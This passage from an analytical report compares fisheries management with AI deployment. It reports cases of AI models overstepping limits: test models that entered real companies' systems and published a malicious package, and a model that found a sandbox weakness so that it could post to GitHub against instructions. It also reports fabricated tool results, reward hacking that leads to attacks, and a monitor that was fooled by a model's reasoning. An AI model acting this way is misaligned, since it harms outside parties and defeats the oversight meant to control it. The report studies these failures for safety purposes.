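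The FDA is still developing its rules for medical AI. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that AI is also among the agency's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the agency, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres build and use themselves. These centres may be better placed than an outside manufacturer to withhold alerts for a few randomly chosen patients, because they control both the model and the patients' care.

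## OpenAI's simulation of a deployment before release

In June 2026 OpenAI described a way to learn something about a new model before releasing it. OpenAI takes real ChatGPT conversations, has the unreleased model write the next reply, and counts how often it misbehaves. It uses the counts to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release, and can then check the forecasts. Most were fairly close, but a few were badly wrong. The forecasts don't test how OpenAI decides what to do next.

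### How the replay works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
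4. Have another AI model grade the replies under fixed instructions, and record how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After the release, grade a sample of real replies in the same way and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as inventing search results.

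Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. For the earlier releases, the researchers worked retrospectively, using outcomes they already had. They registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, when the model was already in use. The new forecasts were still blind because nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April.

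### Better than difficult prompts

For nine of the content categories, OpenAI's usual tests include difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Where the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties. No model produced extremist content on these prompts, so they predicted no direction for that category, although its rate in real use rose and fell.

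Nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts were right in 16. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92 per cent figure in its key points without mentioning that it applies only to the larger changes, which makes the method look more reliable than it is.

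According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or about 6.7.

Replayed conversations also look less like tests than traditional tests do, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations were tests, it labelled nearly all the traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.1 per cent of the replayed conversations and 5.4 per cent of the real ones.

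### No better than assuming no change

For GPT-5.4, the researchers also compared their forecasts with a much simpler one, that every rate would stay where it had been for GPT-5.2. Koons and colleagues had used the same kind of benchmark for mallards. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but did not have a better average score. These five categories show how uneven it was, in cases per 100,000 replies:

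| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast rate was far below GPT-5.2's, but the behaviour became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

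The scoring rule explains how a few categories could decide the comparison. Let *p* be the forecast and *q* the actual rate, both per 100,000. For rare behaviours the penalty is approximately, leaving out a constant,

*p* − *q* ln *p*,

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. For calculator hacking, the simulation's forecast gives −17 and the no-change forecast gives −73, so the simulation loses by about 56 points. It wins by 97 on tool results and loses by almost 100 on false statements of fact. Over all 20 categories it loses by about 65.

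The researchers then tested how easily chance could produce such a result. If each category were equally likely to favour either forecast, the simulation would do at least this well about two-thirds of the time (a p-value of 0.66). The study therefore provides no evidence that the simulation forecasts better overall than assuming no change.

The simulation was more accurate than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. It could therefore be useful as a warning of large changes, provided that the developer can tell a real warning from an error in the simulation.

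### Where the errors came from

Williams and colleagues separated two sources of error. First they took real GPT-5.4 conversations and had GPT-5.4 write the last reply again. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference beyond random noise had to come from the simulation. Then they had GPT-5.4 reply to older GPT-5.2 conversations to see how much the outdated conversations mattered.

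The simulation itself caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main fault was running the model on different software from ChatGPT's. They have since corrected this. A developer can check for this kind of error before a release by replaying the current model's own conversations, but can measure the effect of outdated conversations only after people start using the new model.

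Misbehaviour rates also drifted while a single model was in use, typically by more than they changed from one model to the next. More recent conversations may therefore give better forecasts. But some of the drift could be due to OpenAI adjusting the models' instructions during those months.

Coding agents are harder to simulate, because one task can involve hundreds of actions on files and online services. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has another AI model make up the responses to these actions. That model can consult the original conversation, a copy of the code and a database of past responses, and it can read from the network but not change anything. OpenAI then asked a judge model to tell real conversations from simulated ones. The judge wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time without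 these aids and 49.5 per cent with them, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

### What the sample leaves out

The ChatGPT sample excludes temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all conversations from employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, and people who do not let OpenAI use their data. It also excludes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. Much of the use with serious consequences probably falls into these groups, and someone planning a crime has an obvious reason to choose a temporary chat.

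OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of one million, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce it about ten times a day. OpenAI still relies on adversarial testing for such risks.

The automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour has been tested on one real case, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The search would have found it before the release. Calculator hacking was the only new fault that the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, and it was fairly common, so the result is weak evidence of how well the search would find rarer faults.

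### Use since June 2026

OpenAI now publishes such forecasts with some releases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of a new family, would produce forbidden sexual content in 0.07 per cent of replies, up from 0.05 per cent. OpenAI judged the rate low enough and released the model. The card's discussion of this forecast does not specify how large an increase would have been too large.

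OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but by July it had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly check them. It promised to make such checks a priority. In *GPT-5.6: The System Card*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains more generally that many of OpenAI's measurements are incompatible with those in earlier cards because the methods have changed. An improved simulation may well forecast better, but without a continuous record no one, including OpenAI, can confirm this.

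The evidence supported one forecast, that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without approval, would be more common with Sol than with GPT-5.5. The forecast came from a replay of OpenAI's internal coding work, and monitoring of Sol's real use inside the company showed an increase of similar size. OpenAI released Sol with advice to supervise it on long coding tasks and pointed out that the absolute rates were low.

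For the next flagship, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's replies as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of Sol's. But Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original conversations, which came from a mix of models. Excluding tasks where either model showed this suspicion made little difference, and Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, although a model could suspect a test without writing it down. The card's sections on safety and alignment list no forecast for ChatGPT conversations, so they provide no check on the July forecasts for Sol.

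Outsiders can try a weaker version of the method. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were typically within a factor of about three of the real rates, but the errors were about 37 times larger for the categories most connected with tool use and long tasks.

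Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four developers. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's testing tool, the two rankings were almost the same. Petri instead generates whole conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether the rankings agree because ordinary conversations reveal serious risks or because both methods mostly measure how good a model is in general.

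### A forecast is not a policy

Unlike management strategy evaluation, OpenAI's replay is not a closed loop, because the user's message is already written and the simulation ends after the new model replies once. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts in early experiments, but those experiments don't show how people would behave after OpenAI tightened or loosened a safeguard.

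OpenAI has checked how well its simulated deployment predicts what it observes after release, but it has not tested the rule that turns this forecast into a release decision. The equivalent in a fishery would be checking how well a simulated stock predicts the next survey without testing the rule that turns the survey into a catch limit.

Recording forecasts in advance is still valuable. Walters had watched fisheries analysts throw out estimates that surprised them, which is harder to do unnoticed when a forecast is on record. After seeing the GPT-5.4 outcomes, Williams and colleagues found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of false statements as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The mistake had made their method look slightly better than assuming no change. They corrected it and published the results from before and after, so readers can see that the correction made the method look worse.

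But these checks cover only the models that OpenAI releases. If the simulation wrongly forecasts a serious fault and OpenAI retrains the model, nobody will use the original version, so no data will show that the forecast was wrong. The hospital that refused ECMO to patients with a poor prognosis had the same problem.

A developer can also make a poor decision with an accurate forecast, as the manager in the forecast trap did. This could have happened with the ChatGPT update of April 2025, which made the model's answers more flattering. None of the 20 categories covers flattery in general, though two cover emotional dependence and the reinforcement of delusions. The search for new faults might still have caught the flattery before release. But OpenAI launched the update despite its testers' doubts, and it might have disregarded a forecast too.

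### What a closed-loop test would need

Some parts of a closed-loop test already exist. OpenAI tests its models with simulated users whose conversations about mental health develop in response to the model's answers, and with automated attackers that change their approach when an attempt fails. Both currently test the AI model, but a closed-loop test would use them to test the developer's rule over several rounds of monitoring and response.

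Suppose a service handles one million conversations a month, 1,000 of which contain dangerous requests, and a classifier flags and blocks 90 per cent of those 1,000. The number of flags then falls by a quarter every month. As in the hypothetical example where a classifier's flags halved, people may be giving up or learning to rephrase their requests, so the test has one operating model for each explanation.

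| Month | Flags in both cases | Missed if people give up | Missed if people rephrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 675 | 75 | 325 |
| 3 | 506 | 56 | 494 |
| 4 | 380 | 42 | 620 |

A developer could forecast the number of flags perfectly in both cases. If its written rule is to relax the filter once flags have fallen by half, it will relax the filter in month 4. That is reasonable if people have given up, but if they are rephrasing their requests, the filter is by then missing six times as many dangerous requests as at the start.

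Under a second rule, the developer also has an AI grader check a random sample of 100,000 conversations each month that the classifier did not flag. The developer relaxes the filter only if the sample also contains fewer dangerous requests than in month 1, and retrains the classifier if it contains more than twice as many. The sample should contain about 10 dangerous requests in month 1. If people rephrase, it will contain about 32 in month 2, and the developer will retrain. If retraining restores the classifier and people then start rephrasing again, the number of missed requests will alternate between 100 and 325 instead of continuing to rise.

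This rule works only if the grader is very accurate. If the grader wrongly marks one in 1,000 harmless conversations as dangerous, it adds about 100 false alarms to every sample. The first count is then about 110, so the developer will retrain only if a later count exceeds 220. Even if the classifier missed every dangerous request, the count would reach only about 200, and the developer would not retrain. A developer who simulated the rule with a perfect grader would therefore approve it, even though it fails in practice. OpenAI warns that its own graders may be imprecise for rare behaviours, so a realistic test would need to include grader errors and delays in noticing harm.

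The test would also have to score each rule by the dangerous requests that got through, which the simulation records even though the developer never sees them, and by how many harmless requests the filter blocked. Making the attackers realistic would probably be the hardest part, because a developer's logs show how people responded to safeguards it has already used but offer much less guidance about safeguards it has never tried. The developer could deal with this uncertainty as fisheries scientists deal with unknown death rates, by running the same rule against attackers who adapt quickly, slowly or not at all.

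## The 2026 cybersecurity test incidents and what incident reports can teach

A simulation covers only the failures its designers think of. In the summer of 2026, several AI developers discovered a failure they had not thought of. Their AI models had entered the systems of real companies during tests of hacking ability, in most cases because someone had left a supposedly sealed test connected to the internet. The cases were few, and most had gone unnoticed for months. They show how hard it is to learn from rare events, especially when finding them depends partly on chance.

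### Four incidents at Anthropic

The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which an AI model has to find a piece of secret information on a simulated network. Anthropic told its Claude models in the prompts that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released products, which is normal when a developer is measuring what a model can do.

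Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity evaluations after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents found in 141,006 test runs. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

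| AI model | What happened | How it treated the real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered outside systems after its intended target became unreachable | Assumed they belonged to the exercise, though it tried eight times to abandon the task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Entered a real company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was a permitted target and continued |
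| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | Explained away the evidence that they were real and continued |
| Internal research model | Entered outside systems it found online | Eventually concluded that they were real and stopped |

### A diagnosis that changed in six weeks

In July Anthropic thought the incidents were mainly a failure of the test set-up. The models had been misinformed, and in their reasoning they repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic also noticed that only the newest of the three models it then knew about had stopped on its own. It said this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three uncontrolled cases could not establish a trend.

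By September it had changed its mind, after its researchers reran the models from various points in the transcripts and altered the evidence to see what made a difference. They showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, and the copies classed 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified the evidence as real for about 1 per cent of its actions.

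The researchers also reran the test from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of these reruns, up from about 11 per cent, but it still went ahead in roughly 45 per cent, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route.

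Anthropic now blames two faults in the models as well as the open connection. It calls these faults recklessness and biased reasoning, the latter meaning that a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. Anthropic also admits that it should not have relied only on what Claude wrote to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

The reruns also undermined the one hopeful sign from July. When the researchers restarted the research model from the point where it had originally stopped, it stopped again only about 5.5 per cent of the time. Anthropic had drawn its tentative lesson about newer models from what was probably a lucky outcome.

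Anthropic's later evidence for improvement is better but still mixed. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. But the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did so in only 21 and 22 per cent. These figures make Mythos 5 look like an outlier and don't show steady progress from one model to the next. Anthropic warns against relying on the exact ranking, partly because models that judged this version to be a simulation were right.

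### The set-up, the model's disposition or both

Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been sealed. They also would not have happened if the models had checked whether they were allowed to enter the systems they found. When an incident requires both a faulty set-up and a model disposed to overstep, counting incidents cannot show how much of the problem lies in each.

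Suppose two developers each run 10,000 tests and find two incidents.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests wrongly connected to the internet | 10 | 100 |
| Share of those in which the model enters a real system | 20% | 2% |
| Incidents | 2 | 2 |
| Incidents if all 10,000 tests were connected | 2,000 | 200 |

The two companies' incident files look the same, but Developer A's model is ten times as likely to overstep. Sealing the tests would end the incidents at both companies, but it would not change how the models behave where internet access is intentional, as it is for many customers who use AI agents. To tell the two situations apart, a developer has to count the tests that were open to the internet but had no incident, and incident reports leave those out.

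In July, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found six with intrusions, or about one in 23,500. We can learn little from that rate about a model's disposition to intrude, because in most of those runs the model may never have had an open connection or a reason to look for one.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has better data for this purpose. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. The model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 per cent, and its actions affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 11 to 35 per cent. Mythos 5 could therefore overstep even when no connection had been left open by mistake. But this was still a hacking exercise with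 the safeguards switched off, so the result doesn't show how the model behaves in ordinary use.

Meta and Google had similar incidents. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that a configuration error by Irregular gave one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model then broke into another company's service. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a test in May, also run by Irregular. Google said that it did not consider the behaviour misalignment, and that Gemini stopped once it determined that the companies were real.

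Google may be right, but Anthropic made a similar claim in July and withdrew it after running experiments. Anthropic's research model had also stopped, but it usually would not have stopped again. Google's statement, as Xinhua reports it, mentions no reruns.

Errors by one testing company, Irregular, contributed to the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, so the three should not be counted as independent confirmations of the same problem. Similarly, one bad survey of northern cod could look like ten separate pieces of evidence. The similarities between the three incidents may therefore reflect Irregular's tests more than AI models in general. OpenAI's case was different because its models found their own way out of a closed environment.

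### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic acted before it had settled how much each cause had contributed. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a new program that monitors tests as they run. If a model tries to break out or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the program blocks the action, ends the test and alerts a person.

Anthropic also asked outside testers who work with unreleased, less protected models to verify that a test is sealed before it starts. It asked them to make sure that the task can be solved, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it. It also asked them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". The old wording only stated that the model had no access, so it didn't forbid access when that statement was false.

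To address the models' disposition, Anthropic is expanding training on deliberately impossible tasks, where a model is rewarded for stopping. Its checks before release now include a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution, a combination it had never tested before. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the incidents independently but does not appear to have published its findings yet.

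### Why the file misleads

Incident files also mislead about which hazards are common. Suppose two hazards each occur 100 times in a year. People report one half the time and the other 2 per cent of the time, so the file shows 50 cases against 2. A developer who ranks hazards by number of reports will treat the first as 25 times as important as the second, although they are equally common.

Acting on the file can make this worse. Suppose the developer adds a special monitor for the first hazard, which raises its reporting rate to 80 per cent, and also fixes half of its causes. The first hazard now occurs 50 times and produces 40 reports, while the second still occurs 100 times and produces 2. The second hazard is now twice as common as the first but appears in the file one-twentieth as often.

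Dividing each count by its reporting rate would correct for this (50 / 0.5 and 2 / 0.02 both give 100), but nobody knows the low rate well. If it were 1 per cent, two reports would mean 200 cases, and if it were 4 per cent, they would mean 50. A hazard with 100 occurrences a year and a 2 per cent reporting rate also has a 13 per cent chance of producing no reports that year.

Differences this large are plausible. In *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital staff had not reported 86 per cent of the events that harmed patients, partly because they misunderstood what counted as harm.

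Automated monitors also miss some incidents more often than others. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, an AI model that reviews transcripts afterwards, on three of the incidents. It flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the figure rose to about 50 per cent. The monitor caught the research model's intrusion, but probably only because that model had noticed the harm and written about it. A file built from these alerts would have left out the worst of the three incidents and included the one in which the model acknowledged the harm.

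People report some incidents that automated monitors miss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Yan and colleagues (2025) of incidents in cloud services for generative AI, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. These were operational incidents, so the share may differ for safety failures. The figure also covers only detected incidents, so it does not show how many both people and monitors missed.

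People did not catch the intrusions in Anthropic's tests. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed anything. The earliest incident happened in January and might still be unknown without OpenAI's disclosure.

### The hot stove effect

When there are only a handful of events, a developer can also learn too much from one of them. Denrell and March (2001) called this problem the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. People repeat what has worked and drop what has failed, so if something fails early through bad luck, they stop trying it and never collect the data that would correct their impression. A mistaken impression from an early success tends to get corrected, because the success leads to more trials.

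Suppose a practice fails 20 per cent of the time and would be worth keeping at any failure rate below 30 per cent. A manager who drops it after the first failure has a 67 per cent chance of doing so within five trials. If the first trial fails, the recorded failure rate will stay at 100 per cent because the manager will run no more trials.

Something like this may have happened while Anthropic was training Mythos 5. Anthropic had early versions of training tasks designed to teach models to respect limits, but it also had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and released the one without. Employees found that version much more usable, though it did slightly worse on alignment tests, a difference within the usual variation between training runs. Later experiments suggested that the tasks were not a particular cause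 of laziness and that adding more of them reduced biased reasoning. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake, which it discovered only because it kept experimenting with the tasks after dropping them.

The incidents could have a similar effect on testing. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and then resumed them under the new rules. The UK institute no longer gives models internet access by default. If all testers did the same permanently, they would lose their best evidence of how models behave on the real internet. Anthropic allows for exceptions when a tester can reliably detect and stop a model that goes too far.

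Denrell and March found that adapting more slowly reduces the bias but also prolongs the use of practices that really are bad. In safety decisions, that delay can cause serious harm. If a test can damage companies that never agreed to take part, stopping after a single incident may be right even if the incident was bad luck. The argument for adapting slowly is stronger when the suspect practice is itself a safeguard, as Anthropic's training tasks were.

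### Near misses

People tend to make the opposite mistake when luck prevents harm. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate a manager whose space mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by chance. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. In further experiments, people who knew of earlier near misses chose riskier options than those who didn't, because the danger felt smaller to them.

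A harmless outcome justifies some reassurance, but it is usually weak evidence of safety. Suppose that 20 tests have been open to the internet and none caused serious harm. If each test had a 1 in 100 chance of causing serious harm, there would still be an 82 per cent chance that none of the 20 caused any. If each had a 1 in 20 chance, that figure would be 36 per cent.

The Mythos 5 incident involved this kind of luck. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed the malicious package belonged to security companies, which were checking new software in isolation. The repository removed the package within an hour. A developer could take this as proof that the safeguards work, or ask what would have happened if an ordinary company had installed the package first.

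METR (2026) classed two attacks on its systems by outsiders as near misses and spent more on security, even though it believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) discuss this ambiguity in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*. They point out that when a pilot avoids a collision, it is evidence both that the danger is real and that the airline can handle it. They suggest that organisations with little experience study each event in great detail, consider several interpretations of it, and treat near misses and imagined alternatives as additional data. Anthropic's reruns put the last suggestion into practice by generating hundreds of alternative histories from one transcript.

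They also warn that an organisation can settle on a shared interpretation that is wrong. Anthropic might have done so if it had stopped at its July account, which was coherent and matched what the models had written.

### What developers must report

New laws require developers to report some incidents, but mostly after serious harm. Sidhu and colleagues compare three of them:

- The EU AI Act covers "serious incidents", which include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The deadline is 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for the rest. Near misses do not count.
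- California's SB 53 covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it. It also covers one kind of event that need not have harmed anyone, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls and thereby makes a catastrophe materially more likely. This does not apply if the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. Developers have 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
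- New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition. An earlier version would have set the bar at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

California's definition probably does not cover the incidents in Anthropic's tests, since nobody was hurt and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything. The European definition is harder to apply, because Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records at a real company. Either way, a regulator that received only the reports these laws require might not have learned about some of the year's most informative failures.

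Some researchers therefore want developers to report every incident and near miss. Sidhu and colleagues note that this would mean more work for companies and for the authorities that read the reports. They also point out that the AI industry has no widely used system for collecting reports of near misses, although other high-risk industries do.

### The case for reporting anyway

Aviation provides the best-known argument for such a system. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

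The US government responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others report their own mistakes and near misses. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations they report promptly. Flying has become much safer since then, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, so the trend can't show how much the reports contributed. NASA warns that the number of reports about a problem does not show how common it is.

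That limitation matters less if the purpose is to find hazards. Two reports of a hazard are too few to estimate how often it occurs, but they may be enough to show how it arises and where else to look. OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure was useful in this way. Anthropic began its search two days later and found three incidents within a day of starting.

It also shows the weakness of relying on voluntary announcements. Google's incidents happened in May, two months before OpenAI's disclosure, but Google did not confirm them until 18 September. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, noted that Google had been one of the only AI labs that hadn't disclosed a security lapse. Before Google's confirmation, anyone comparing the companies by their published incidents would have ranked it among the safest.

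## Where the comparison between fisheries and AI deployment holds and fails

This table compares the eight cases. The last column is partly judgement, because nobody compared a manager who learned from the data with one who ignored it, except in simulations.

| Case | Learned from | Left unmeasured | Did the policy limit its own data? | Could the manager reverse the error? | Effect of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
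| Simulated fishery | Yearly counts | Growth at larger stock sizes | Yes | Yes, by letting the stock grow | Harmed |
| Northern cod before 1992 | Catch rates and surveys | Errors shared by every age group | Partly, as crews fished where cod gathered | Not for decades | Probably harmed |
| Rivers, coasts and waterfowl | Past records and yearly counts | Effects of policies nobody tried | Yes | Usually, but slowly | Mostly failed to occur |
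| Whales and tuna | Simulations, then surveys and catches | Conditions outside the simulated range | Partly | Yes, at the next review or sooner | Probably helped tuna; the IWC never used its rule |
| ChatGPT update, April 2025 | User ratings and A/B tests | Whether people got sound advice | No, but training and testing both measured approval | Yes, within days | Probably harmed the launch decision, then helped to correct it |
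| Hospital models | Records of treated patients | Outcomes without treatment | Yes | The model, yes; deaths, no | Harmed in simulation |
| OpenAI's replay | Old conversations | Users' reactions and very rare faults | Yes, as unreleased models produce no outcomes | Yes, before release | Unclear |
| Cybersecurity tests, 2026 | Transcripts of incidents | Open connections that led to no incident | Partly, as monitors missed some cases | The set-up, yes; the intrusions, no | Helped, after a wrong first diagnosis |

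### Why the data did not correct the mistake

In the cases where learning did harm, or probably did, someone chose a policy because of data that could not reveal the mistake. In the simulated fishery and the hospitals, the policy itself kept the evidence from being seen. OpenAI had plenty of data in April 2025, but the data measured approval. The cod scientists mistook one bad survey for many separate confirmations. A developer that guards against only one of these problems is still exposed to the others.

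Data that depend on the policy are not harmful by themselves. The mallard programme learned little about the effects of hunting, but nobody has shown that its yearly updates led to worse seasons. The worst harm comes when a manager abandons a reasonable policy because of misleading evidence. How long the harm lasts depends on how quickly the manager can undo the decision. OpenAI restored an older version of ChatGPT within days, while the northern cod stock is still below its 1980s average.

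Eight instructive cases cannot show how often learning makes decisions worse, but they suggest what to look for in AI deployment. Some conditions there are better than in a fishery, and others are worse.

### Faster data and better experiments

A salmon manager gets one count a year, while the developer of a popular chatbot can collect a million observations in a day and choose at random who gets which version. Suppose a fault appears in 10 of every 100,000 conversations, and a new version raises that to 15. The developer needs about 800,000 conversations with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. If the service handles 100 million conversations a day and the new version gets 1 per cent of them, that takes less than a day. Unlike the dam operators on the Columbia River, the developer can compare two randomly chosen groups over the same days, so a news event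 or a school holiday affects both equally.

This advantage shrinks quickly as harms become rarer. If the fault instead rises from one to two in every 10 million conversations, the developer needs about 235 million conversations with each version, which takes nearly eight months at the same rate. The four versions of GPT-5 that Williams and colleagues studied came out within about seven months, so the developer might not have an answer until the version was out of date. Giving the new version to half of all users would cut the wait to five days, but it would expose that half to the fault.

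A developer can also copy its system and change one thing, which no manager can do with a fish stock. The cod scientists had no second stock to help them separate the effects of fishing from those of cold water. Anthropic took a partly trained copy of Claude Mythos 5 and trained it further with extra tasks that reward a model for respecting limits. It then compared this copy with the released version, which came from the same starting point. In scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, scored from 1 (best) to 10, the starting point averaged 5.2, the released version 4.1 and the copy with extra tasks 2.8. If little else differed between the two later versions, the extra tasks probably caused the gap between them, although with one training run for each, some of it could be due to chance.

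Developers can even build a faulty copy of a model on purpose. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored, then put it in a simplified simulation of the incident in which OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face. This version attacked the simulated company in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models tested did. The result suggests that cheating learned in training can lead to more serious misbehaviour, and Anthropic could test this without harming anyone.

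Restoring an old version is quick, but it does not undo what has happened in the meantime. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work unaided for long periods, that found a better way to train a small language model as part of a public contest. OpenAI had told it to post the result only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted the result on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cited it. The method was harmless, but a leaked password or the recipe for a weapon would have been just as hard to take back.

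### New models, adaptive attackers and competitors

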